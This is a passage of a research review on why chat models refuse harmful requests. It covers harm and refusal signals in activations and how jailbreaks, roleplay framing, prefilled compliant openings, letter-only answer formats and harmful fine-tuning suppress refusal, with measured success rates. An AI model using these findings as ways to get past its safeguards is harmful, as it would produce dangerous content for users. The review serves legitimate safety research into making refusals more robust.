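If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a jailbreak could suppress one without changing the other. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of these prompts. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

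Chua and colleagues found that three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B affected the harm and refusal signals differently. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal. Prompts that reworded the request did the reverse, and prompts that hid the request in computer code suppressed both. A prefilled opening leaves both signals intact at the end of the request.

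The model complied with the reworded requests even though its activations pointed along the refusal direction, so a high reading on that direction before the answer does not commit the model to refusing.

Chua and colleagues also looked for harm recognition in the answers, using a direction they extracted from the first 32 answer tokens. The harm signal returned strongly for the persona and rewording jailbreaks, and more weakly for the code jailbreak. They conclude that the model recognises the harm while writing, but too late to change course.

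The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. The direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, so it may only reflect the harmful text already in the answer. Chua and colleagues also measured each kind of jailbreak at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look as strong as possible. They did not test whether an earlier signal would have led to a refusal.

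### Concern while reading, refusal while answering

A small study of clinical requests found a wider gap between recognition and refusal. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model, 20 unsafe requests and 20 harmless clinical questions. The unsafe requests included requests to fabricate trial data and to withhold information from patients. Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six.

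Hauke and colleagues used a verbaliser instead of a probe. A verbaliser is a model that turns activations into short, plain-language descriptions. Its developers had trained it together with a second model that reconstructs the activations from the description alone. Hauke and colleagues ran the verbaliser on every token of the request and the answer, at layer 41 of 62. Another model, which was not given the request, labelled each description as neutral, a safety concern or a refusal.

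While Gemma read the request, concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of the 20 harmless questions. Concern also appeared among the six unsafe requests that Gemma answered, so it did not predict whether the model would refuse. Refusal language appeared for only five of the 14 refused requests during reading, but for all 14 during the answer. It never appeared for the six unsafe requests that Gemma answered.

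Hauke and colleagues conclude that the commitment to refuse seems to form only during the answer, but in five out of 14 cases refusal language came earlier. That is not significantly different from zero out of six, so the study is too small to rule out that early refusal language predicts the outcome. The 95% confidence intervals are about 52% to 92% for the 11 out of 14 and about 16% to 61% for the five out of 14.

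The verbaliser's descriptions unsurprisingly contained refusal language for every answer that refused, because by then it was describing activations from the middle of a written refusal. Hauke and colleagues also acknowledge that the descriptions may draw partly on the verbaliser's own knowledge. The study therefore gives better evidence for early concern than for late refusal.

Zhao and colleagues could detect the coming refusal at the template tokens, before the answer began. The two results are compatible if the signal at those tokens is strong enough to shift a cluster but too weak or abstract for the verbaliser to put into words, though neither study tested this.

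### How recognition develops through the layers

Measured across layers, recognition appears more gradual. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports the average position of harmful and harmless prompts along a harm direction in several models. The average for harmful prompts rose steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless prompts stayed close to zero. Sudden jumps at different layers for different prompts could also produce a steady rise in the average, so this result does not show that recognition is gradual for every prompt.

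The token position researchers examine affects what they see across a model's layers. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added single words to the ends of 96 prompts for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B. They used 24 pairs of words, comparing an alarming word, such as "bomb", with a neutral one, such as "garden".

At the added word, 70% to 88% of the difference in activations was specific to that word, and the difference barely predicted whether the model would refuse more often (rank correlation of about 0.2). At the last tokens before the answer, the added words had a shared effect, which was larger than the word-specific part from layer 12 onwards. This shared effect predicted changes in refusal with a rank correlation of 0.65.

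The model appears to turn many specific signals into a common one just before it answers, at the kind of position where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. The late MLPs contributed 73% of this common signal, while direct attention to the alarming word contributed 1%.

### From recognition to refusal

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) tried to find the components that connect recognition to refusal by comparing politically sensitive or harmful prompts with closely matched ordinary ones. In Qwen3-8B, a signal that separated the two kinds of prompt formed at layers 15 and 16. An attention head in layer 17 then picked out the sensitive content, and heads in layers 22 and 23 strengthened a signal towards refusal.

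When Frank disabled the head in layer 17, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. This fits a relay in which one component triggers others, but the effects were small. Swapping the layer 17 head's activations between sensitive and ordinary prompts changed the measured gap between the two kinds of prompt by only about 1%.

Disabling a single head did not stop refusals either. In another model, Phi-4-mini, Frank disabled the equivalent head and the model still refused all 30 requests. Disabling 26 heads across several layers reduced the number of refusals to 18.

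A model may learn to recognise harmful requests and to refuse them on that basis at different stages of training. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), probes could detect political content in a model called Yi, yet the model did not censor its answers. The paper concludes that Yi had learned to detect the content but that its developer had never trained it to act on what it detected.

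Reblitz-Richardson found a similar division in OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released versions from many stages of training. Directions for moral content were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, but the refusal direction in the finished chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest equivalent in the base model. If recognition comes mostly from pretraining and the link to refusal comes mostly from later training, a model could lose that link and still recognise harmful requests.

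### What roleplay does to the link

Roleplay jailbreaks may weaken this link even though the harmful request is still stated explicitly. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and presented both with and without a fictional setting. Models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests without a fictional setting, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 0% and 10.4% with one, averaged over four settings.

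To see what had happened inside the models, they subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. Call this difference *r* for the plain requests and *δ* for the same requests in a roleplay. The share of the original difference that survives is

*ρ* = (*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. A score of 0.5 could mean the difference is half as large, or that it is just as large but has turned by 60 degrees.

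The models refused some requests when they were asked plainly but not when they were set in a roleplay. In the roleplay versions, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 across the tokens of the request, but only 0.09 to 0.14 across the template tokens that open the model's turn. This means recognition largely survived in the request, but little of it showed just before the answer began.

The model still refused some requests in the roleplay, and for those the score at the start of its turn was 0.26 to 0.30. So roleplay removed most of the difference even when the model went on to refuse. A weak signal at that point doesn't guarantee compliance, although the signal was weaker still when the model complied.

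The comparison was also flawed because, for every model except Gemma, the plain requests came with a system message (a general instruction placed before the conversation) and the roleplay requests did not. But Gemma, which had no system message in either case, showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 in the request and 0.11 at the start of its turn.

Chowdhury and colleagues then added the missing difference back at the start of the model's turn. This restored refusal in 100% of cases at the best settings, but they had chosen those settings using the same requests. In a separate test on held-out requests, they steered models to undo the effect of the fictional scenario. Harmful compliance fell, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points for Llama and 87.4 points for Gemma.

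These results show that activations at the start of the model's turn can cause a refusal. They don't show that the edits restored the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, because a model with that link working could treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

### What refusal responds to in four models

A refusal may also depend on only part of what the model registers. Reblitz-Richardson studied this with closely matched pairs of requests that called for opposite moral judgements. Copying activations from one request to the other changed both the model's moral judgement and its tendency to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson then copied only the part of the activations along a harm direction, or along a broader set of directions for moral content, and measured how much of the full effect remained.

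| Model | Effect on refusal, harm direction only | Effect on refusal, broader moral directions | Effect on moral judgement, broader moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.54 | About 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Not tested this way | Not tested this way | Not tested this way |

In OLMo, the broader moral directions had a large effect on moral judgement but no more effect on refusal than the harm direction alone. Refusal in that model seems to respond to a narrow harm signal and to be unaffected by much of what the model uses to judge right and wrong. In Llama, refusal responded to moral content about as broadly as moral judgement did. Qwen fell in between, and for GPT-OSS the only evidence is a correlation between its refusal and harm directions.

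The evidence is thin even for OLMo, which was tested most fully. The OLMo result rests on 42 pairs of requests, and the Qwen result on 19. For OLMo, the confidence interval for a related measure of the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a test where the harm lay in the user's stated intent.

The models also differed in how early in their layers refusals became fixed. In Llama, copying in activations from a less harmful request reliably weakened the refusal signal below layer 15 but no longer did so at layer 16. In OLMo, the same kind of change still worked at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured what refusal responds to. In GPT-OSS, changes to the model's written reasoning could reverse its decision.

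The result for Llama therefore doesn't tell us how many compliant tokens it could write and still refuse.

### Do probes detect harm or just alarming words?

Much of this evidence depends on being able to read harm from activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mostly learn the vocabulary and style of their training datasets. Their probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but on two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests they flagged between 0% and 43.4%, depending on the model and the training data.

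Wang and colleagues then replaced the dangerous parts of harmful requests with harmless ones, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these requests as harmful. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions in a different style, accuracy recovered to between 82.7% and 100%. The probes also classified 40% to 80% of harmless requests with alarming words as harmful.

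A classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, and probes on a model's first layer reached 94% to 98%. A high score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the vocabulary is easy to detect there.

The objection also applies to the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. If harmful and harmless requests come from different datasets, a harmful request that the model answered might resemble the other harmful ones only because of its style. The reply inversion test is stronger evidence, because a direction that captured only writing style should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm.

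Kwon found a less severe problem with a different probe. Its average score was 0.97 for harmful requests in the style of its training data, 0.49 for harmful requests in an unfamiliar style, and 0.21 for harmless requests with alarming words. So the probe could tell harm from alarming words to some extent, but its scores depended heavily on phrasing. After training on more varied data, it caught more harmful requests, but its false alarm rate on the harmless ones rose from 12% to 64%.

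When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were safe, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset, so the researchers don't conclude that models fail to understand harm. The models can judge whether a request is harmful when asked, but this leaves open whether they also do so when simply answering a request.

Alarming vocabulary can affect the model as well as the probe. Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that eight models had answered, and refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. Qwen3.5-4B could often identify the word that didn't belong when asked in a separate conversation, but even those words made it refuse more. A probe that responds to such words is a poor measure of harm, but it may still detect something that influences refusal.

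But the added words may also have changed how the model interpreted the request. In a related test on harmless prompts, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted in 98.6% of refusals.

### What would show that the model uses the signal?

The best evidence that a model uses a harm signal comes from changing the signal on requests that were not used to find it. Zhang and colleagues did this for the shared signal from alarming words. Adding it just before the answer raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points across the eight models. Subtracting it removed 41% to 92% of the extra refusals that an alarming word had caused. Random directions of the same size changed refusal rates by at most two points.

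This is good evidence that the signal causes refusals, but it could still represent refusal rather than harm. For the signal to count as recognition, editing it should also change how the model answers a separate question about harm, as in the reply inversion test. Editing it should not change how the model handles clearly harmless requests, but the roleplay edits in Llama and Gemma did.

If a model uses a harm signal, that signal should help predict which requests the model refuses. Kwon tested this with a weakened prefill, after which one model refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29. The strength of the harm signal predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, while request length and the number of alarming words did no better than chance. The link is modest, and the topic or seriousness of the requests might explain some of it.

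The most direct test of a relay would change recognition at the end of the request while holding the activations at the template tokens fixed. If recognition affects refusal through those tokens, the effect should disappear. Any effect that remains must reach the answer by another route. Chowdhury and colleagues tried a related test on components within Llama, but holding later components fixed had no clearer effect than holding comparison components fixed, so they could not identify the pathway.

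## How many tokens does it take to commit a model to complying?

A chat model can recognise a harmful request, and even prepare to refuse it, before it starts its answer. Whether it then refuses depends heavily on the first few tokens it writes. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions at the start of an answer and leaves later predictions close to those of the base model. They call this shallow safety alignment. If they are right, safety training does little to stop a model from complying once it has begun an answer without its usual refusal.

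### Measuring how deep safety training goes

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. Both versions read the same harmful request and the same opening of a harmful answer, and each then gave its probabilities for the next token. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At token *k* of the answer it is

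KL(*k*) = Σ P_safe(*v*) × ln[P_safe(*v*) / P_base(*v*)]

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Suppose only two first words are possible, one that begins an apology and one that begins an offer of help. If the safety-trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If the two models are choosing between two words later in the answer, and one gives them 50% each while the other gives them 60% and 40%, it is only about 0.02.

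The divergence, averaged over the harmful answers, was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. So once a harmful answer had begun, the safety-trained models continued it much as the base models would.

The measure gives the size of a difference but not what the difference consists of. Chat training also teaches a model to answer in a certain tone and format, so part of the early peak may be unrelated to safety. Changing the opening of an answer and observing what follows gives better evidence.

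The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The rate for the base version of Gemma fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. These models had no safety training and were continuing the apology the way apologies usually continue. A model can therefore look safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

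In the opposite test, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful output rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as the researchers planted more tokens of a harmful answer.

Further training can remove the protection just as easily. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates. The updates changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens.

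### Why training changes the opening most

Qi and colleagues pointed out that standard training data contain few answers that start to comply and then stop. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how models learn. In ordinary training on example answers, the push to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word 98%, because the refusal is already under way, the push is 0.02. Training therefore mostly affects the words that start the refusal.

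Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the model gives every token after a certain position a probability above 1 − *ε*, the effect of training on its predictions there is at most a constant times √(2*ε*). When *ε* is 0.02, √(2*ε*) is 0.2. But they found that in two Llama base models given 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5. At that level √(2*ε*) equals 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees a small effect. They say the measurements support only a softer version of their assumption. Their argument explains why training should change predictions for later tokens less, but it doesn't show that the change should be close to zero.

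Other factors probably contribute to this. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training methods penalise a model for moving away from its starting point, which favours changing only a few influential tokens. Refusals also tend to open with the same few words, which makes those words easy to learn. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive more of the training signal because every later prediction depends on them.

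Shallow alignment is not inevitable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less likely safety training makes each token of an unsafe answer. Even between tokens 20 and 100, well beyond the opening, the baseline training method produced an average reduction of 3.3 on a logarithmic scale, and a modified method raised this to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, the baseline made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model, and the modified method made it about 8,100 times less likely.

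Training can also move the peak. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model learns to assess the request in writing before it decides how to respond. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions peaks near the token that states the decision and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses training that relies on the model's own reasoning, and reports that the divergence stays high throughout the reasoning and the answer. A model trained to reason will also differ from its base model in style, so the second result is weaker evidence that the model could still refuse late in an answer.

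### How refusals decline with depth

Refusal-depth curves measure that ability directly. *Any-Depth Alignment* used long harmful answers from a GPT model that the researchers had trained to misbehave. They started the tested model's reply with the first part of each answer, let the model continue, and searched its next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases.

Without a prefill, the models refused nearly 100% of the requests in one standard set. After 25 prefilled tokens, refusal rates fell below 10%, including for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, was more resistant, but after 100 tokens it refused fewer than 25% of the requests. After 500 tokens, Gemma 2 refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the set.

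These figures don't directly measure the rate of harmful answers, because some answers neither refuse nor help. The search also stops at 50 tokens, so a model that refuses after 60 would count as not refusing.

Lyu and colleagues counted harmful answers instead. They trained the chat version of Llama 2 further on ordinary refusals, then inserted harmful text of four lengths into its answers. In one test they put the text at the start of the answer, and in the other they let a refusal begin, cut it off at a random point and put the text there.

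| Harmful tokens planted | Harmful answers, text at the start | Harmful answers, text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Most of the loss occurs within the first 25 tokens. Planting 100 tokens instead adds only nine percentage points to the loss, and the smaller differences between neighbouring rows are within the variation between repeated runs.

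The two columns are almost the same, which is harder to explain if safety depends only on the first few tokens. In the second test, the model's first tokens were a refusal, but a short harmful passage still redirected it. Models seem to continue whatever they wrote most recently, and an earlier refusal gives little protection. *R*(*k*), the probability of refusal after *k* compliant tokens, therefore cannot depend on *k* alone.

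### What fades as the planted text grows

The models behind these curves date from 2025 or earlier. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) studied prefills in newer models, including Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, and followed the activations from token to token. They used a "Jacobian lens", which estimates which words a model's activations at a given layer will make more likely in its later output. They scored the activations for refusal words, such as "sorry" and "unable", and for harm words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous", with zero set to the average for harmless conversations.

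Both scores fell over the course of the prefill. By the end, the refusal score had dropped to about the harmless level, while the harm score was still above that level. The refusal score was also higher in attacks that failed. This is partly expected, because a model writing a refusal should score highly for refusal words.

Yang and colleagues also pushed the refusal score back up during the prefill and the answer, and attacks succeeded much less often. So the fading signal probably affects the outcome. On average the signal fades gradually, which fits a slow loss of the ability to refuse better than a sudden one.

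### Answers that offer help and then decline

Models seldom begin to comply and then refuse when they write the whole answer themselves, rather than continuing text someone else planted. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) collected 8,512 refusals from seven open models, several released in 2026, with the software always choosing the most likely next token. They examined the refusals that a search for standard openings had missed and found 31, or 0.36% of the total, that began by agreeing to help.

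In 29 of the 31 cases, the model declined before providing anything the user had asked for. A typical answer offers to help with creative writing and then says that the model cannot write fake reviews. In the other two cases, the model gave part of the requested material first. The refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, and within 64 tokens in all but one case. Two small Gemma 4 models produced 24 of the 31, and three of the seven models produced none, so this pattern may be a phrasing habit that particular models have learned.

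A median of 22 tokens is close to the 25 planted tokens after which most models in *Any-Depth Alignment* stopped refusing. The models here still refused, probably because a "but" can follow an offer to help "with writing", whereas a planted answer has already started on the harmful task. The comparison is limited because Howard and colleagues selected these answers for ending in refusal. They don't report how many answers with similar openings went on to comply, which is needed to estimate *R*(*k*). They also cut answers off at 128 tokens, so they would have missed later refusals.

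A model can also depart from its usual refusal by chance, without an attacker. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Howard and colleagues used a high temperature to sample ten answers to each request that a model would normally refuse. At least one answer was coherent and did not refuse for between 14.5% and 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, 43% of samples had departed from the usual wording within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched a known refusal opening. Many of the rest were refusals in different words, so a different opening does not always mean compliance.

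### When refusal words take the lead inside the model

A second way to look for commitment is to examine the model's layers. Howard and colleagues used the logit lens, which takes the activations at an intermediate layer and uses the model's final step to turn them into token probabilities. This shows which token would be most likely if the model stopped at that layer.

They applied it to 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. All 17 began "I'm sorry, but I". "Sorry" was never the leading candidate before layer 22. It led in 14 cases at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The word that starts the actual refusal, such as "cannot", led in no cases at layer 18 and in 10 at layer 22.

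But the outcome was predictable before the models began to answer. A simple classifier reading the last token of the prompt predicted refusal with an AUC of at least 0.992 for each of the seven models.

Howard and colleagues caution that their counts don't identify the point at which the model decides. The logit lens can detect a word only once the activations are roughly in the form the final layer uses, so it could miss an earlier preference for refusing. Also, the model has already written "I'm" before it chooses "sorry", and much of the choice between refusing and complying may already have been made by then.

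### One push or many

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) tested whether a single boost to a harm signal would trigger refusal in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before answering. They added a harm direction at layer 10 during one pass through the model. This raised the log probability of a refusal word by 1.70 at layer 10 and 0.62 at layer 14, but lowered it by 1.31 at the output.

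Kompella and Mahajan then added the same direction at every new token. The model refused 65% of harmful requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same size, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests. They conclude that a refusal develops over many tokens, not in a single pass.

However, the first test measures the probability of one word after one pass, while the second looks at the finished answer. In the first test, the refusal word had a probability of less than one in a quadrillion at the output, with or without the boost. A fairer comparison would add the signal once and let the model finish its answer. Kompella and Mahajan tested the repeated version only in Sarvam, and they acknowledge that models that don't write out their reasoning may behave differently.

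Repeated boosts also worked less well at later layers, restoring refusals in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. Kompella and Mahajan take this to mean that whether the model refuses or complies is determined around layers 11 and 12. That limits where in the stack an intervention works, but it doesn't show how late in the answer one can still work.

### Commitment before the first token

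Asking for a particular form of answer can suppress refusal even without planted text. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They posed the questions both in their original multiple-choice form and without the options.

They measured refusal by the probability that Llama's answer would begin with "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. They concentrated on questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter lowered the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Telling Llama only that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect, so the required answer format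 accounts for most of the change.

Inside Llama, the correct letter gained most of its probability between layers 15 and 18. For open-ended questions, the first word of a refusal gained probability more slowly, from about layer 11 to layer 25. These two curves come from different prompts, so they don't show the letter and the refusal competing. With the letter format, the refusal word's probability stayed near zero throughout.

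To test whether the letter competes with the refusal word, "I", Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the letter. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and that of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random heads in the same layers had little effect. Roughly a third of the probability that the letter lost went to the refusal word, which suggests some competition, but disabling the heads recovered only a small part of the refusals the format had suppressed. In Qwen, the refusal word did not return.

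The study measured only the first token. Telling a model to give one letter and nothing else makes it less likely to refuse and leaves no later token at which it could recover by refusing. On a refusal-depth curve, the effect of this format would appear at a depth of zero.

### A point or a gradient?

Averaged over requests, a model's commitment to complying increases steeply, but not all at once, as a harmful answer gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, most of the models had largely stopped refusing by 25 tokens into a harmful answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 took more tokens to reach a similar state. Individual requests might still have sharp points of no return, at different depths. Testing that would require many answers to the same request at every depth.

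A refusal rate near zero means that the model rarely stops unaided, but it may still be able to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95% after 500 planted tokens by inserting template tokens partway through the answer.

Length and wording are hard to separate in these curves because a longer piece of a harmful answer usually contains more of the harm. Varying the wording more directly made a large difference. When the Llama 2 base model's answers started with "I apologize", 14.4% of them were harmful. Adding "but I cannot", which turns the apology into a refusal, reduced this to 2.1%.

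Compliant openings vary in the same way. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of opening on 50 open models. For most of the large recent models they highlight, the most effective kind worked on between 74% and over 90% of requests, and nearly every request succeeded with at least one kind. Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before it answers, was more resistant, but 75% of requests still succeeded with at least one kind.

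No fixed number of tokens commits a model to complying. Twenty-five tokens of a harmful answer are usually enough in the open models tested, but a general offer of help of about the same length can still be followed by a refusal. An instruction about the answer's format can have much of the same effect without any answer tokens.

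## Why does a prefilled opening win when the harm signal is intact?

A few words of agreement at the start of an answer are often enough to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. Kwon investigated how those words work inside the model, mostly using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One possibility, called active suppression, is that the words suppress a safety mechanism that would otherwise have produced a refusal. Another, called passive conditioning, is that they leave the mechanism intact, and the model complies because language models tend to continue whatever text they have. The experiments mostly support passive conditioning.

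### A strong harm signal and no refusal

Without a prefill, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful requests. When Kwon started its answers with a few words agreeing to help, the model refused 3%. Yet the requests it then complied with had an average harm score of 0.975 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.966 for the requests it refused without a prefill and 0.055 for harmless requests.

Part of this result is true by construction, since a prefill cannot change activations in the prompt. The two groups of harmful requests also come from the same dataset, and the attack worked on nearly all of them, so their averages could hardly have differed much. The more informative finding is that the scores were high to begin with, which suggests that the small model complied even though it had registered the harm.

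The pattern held in four small models and, less completely, in two larger ones.

| Model | Refusals without prefill | Refusals with prefill | Harm score when the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% | Not reported |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 |

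Kwon counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. This method can misclassify a useless answer as compliance, so Kwon also examined 50 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers. Of the 48 without a refusal phrase, 45 contained harmful content and two dodged the request.

An agreeable tone in the prefill was not enough to produce harmful answers. When the prefill was an agreement to write a poem instead, the model still almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% with the usual prefill.

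### Does refusal depend on harm?

An intact harm signal would be irrelevant if the model's refusals depended on something else, such as alarming words. Kwon compared harmful and harmless requests with and without such words, using 120 requests of each kind. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, whatever its wording. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of the harmless requests without them.

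Refusals of harmful requests were already at 100%, so any extra effect of alarming words would not have shown. SmolLM2 refuses less often, so it gives a better test. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words, 59% of harmful requests without them, and 12% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Harm therefore affected refusal much more than wording did.

This comparison led Kwon to withdraw an earlier conclusion that refusal responds to something separate from harm. Kwon had based that conclusion on the low cosine similarity between the directions for harm and refusal, which was only about 0.1 in deep layers. But the similarity was low largely because the data included many harmless requests that the model had refused for their alarming words. A low similarity is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. The reply inversion test that Zhao and colleagues used to separate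 harmfulness from refusal does not depend on this similarity.

### Putting the harm signal back

If the harm signal normally leads to refusal, adding it to the answer should bring some refusals back. Completely overwriting the activations had restored refusals even when the replacements came from harmless requests, so Kwon added only the harm direction at layer 12 and left the rest of the activations unchanged.

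With the prefill in place, the model now refused 48% of harmful requests. Random directions of the same size led to 14% refusals on average, but one of the 24 reached 60%, so some of the effect comes from disrupting the model. When Kwon derived the harm direction from a separate set of requests, it still produced more refusals than random directions did, 42% against 13%.

Kwon then varied where in the answer to add the signal. The test covered 22 tokens, four from the prefill and 18 that the model wrote after it.

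| Where the signal was added | Strength | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | None | 3% |
| All 22 tokens | Normal | 41% |
| First half | Normal | 42% |
| First half | Double | 47% |
| Second half | Double | 6% |
| All 22 tokens | Half | 0% |

Kwon concludes that the prefill takes hold during an early window. But only the first half includes the prefilled tokens, and a follow-up test showed that this matters. Adding the signal only to the model's own tokens, even the early ones, restored refusals in at most 3% of cases. Adding it to the prefilled tokens as well raised the figure to 57%.

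Changing the prefilled tokens was not sufficient either. When the change covered those tokens and only the very start of the model's own text, the model refused 10% of the time. The signal had to be present in the prefill and continue into the early answer.

The gap between 42% and 6% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how long a model can still refuse. The answers also ended after 18 tokens, so a refusal triggered in the second half had little room to appear.

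The wording of the prefill mattered too. With the same harm signal, the refusal rate was 86% after a very short opening, but only 6% to 12% after a longer one that promised detailed help.

### Putting the model back into its refusing state

A single direction captures only part of the difference between refusing and complying. For 260 harmful requests, Kwon recorded the average activations early in the answer, once when the model refused and once when the prefill made it comply. Subtracting one average from the other gives

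*d* = *s*(refusing) − *s*(complying)

Kwon added *d* to the first half of the answers to 100 other harmful requests, with the prefill still in place. The model refused 74% of the requests. A random vector of the same size produced no refusals. Phi-3-mini refused 69% with *d* and 2% with the random vector.

These results show that a model can still refuse after a prefill, but they don't show what normally makes it refuse. The model was already writing an apology during the refusing run, so *d* includes whatever accompanies refusal words. Adding *d* may therefore push the model to write those words without restoring an earlier decision.

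But adding *d* raised refusals of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%, and a push towards apologising should have raised them more. This suggests that the request still affects the answer once the prefill's influence weakens.

### Cutting attention to the prefill

Kwon next tested whether the model has to keep drawing on the prefill in order to go on complying. Suppose a share *W* of a new token's attention goes to the prefill, and an intervention of strength *λ* reduces it. After the remaining attention is scaled back up to 100%, the prefill's share is

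*W*′ = (1 − *λ*)*W* / (1 − *λW*)

At *λ* = 1, the model cannot attend to the prefill. On average the prefill had received only 8.2% of the attention, but blocking that attention early in the answer raised refusals from 3% to 24%. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention from other tokens in the prompt, and the model refused 1% of requests. Halving attention to the prefill had no effect, nor did blocking it later in the answer.

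The early cut raised refusals of harmless requests only slightly, from 0% to 4%. As with the refusing state, its effect depended on what the user had asked for.

Most harmful requests still did not lead to a refusal. One reason is that the intervention cannot change the first token the model writes, because the probabilities for that token come from the last token of the prefill. After that, the model's own words may help it continue the answer.

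### The same test without safety training

The refusals could have returned because the cut released a suppressed safety mechanism. The cut could also have removed what was making the model continue the harmful text, so the model went back to its usual response to such requests.

To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon repeated the experiment on base versions of Qwen2.5, which have no learned refusal mechanism to suppress. Since base models do not refuse, Kwon counted how many answers contained harmful instructions.

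| Change to attention | Chat model, 1.5B | Base model, 1.5B | Base model, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64% | 68% |
| Early attention to the prefill removed | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Equal attention to other tokens removed | 50% | 64% | 66% |
| Late attention to the prefill removed | 53% | 61% | 68% |

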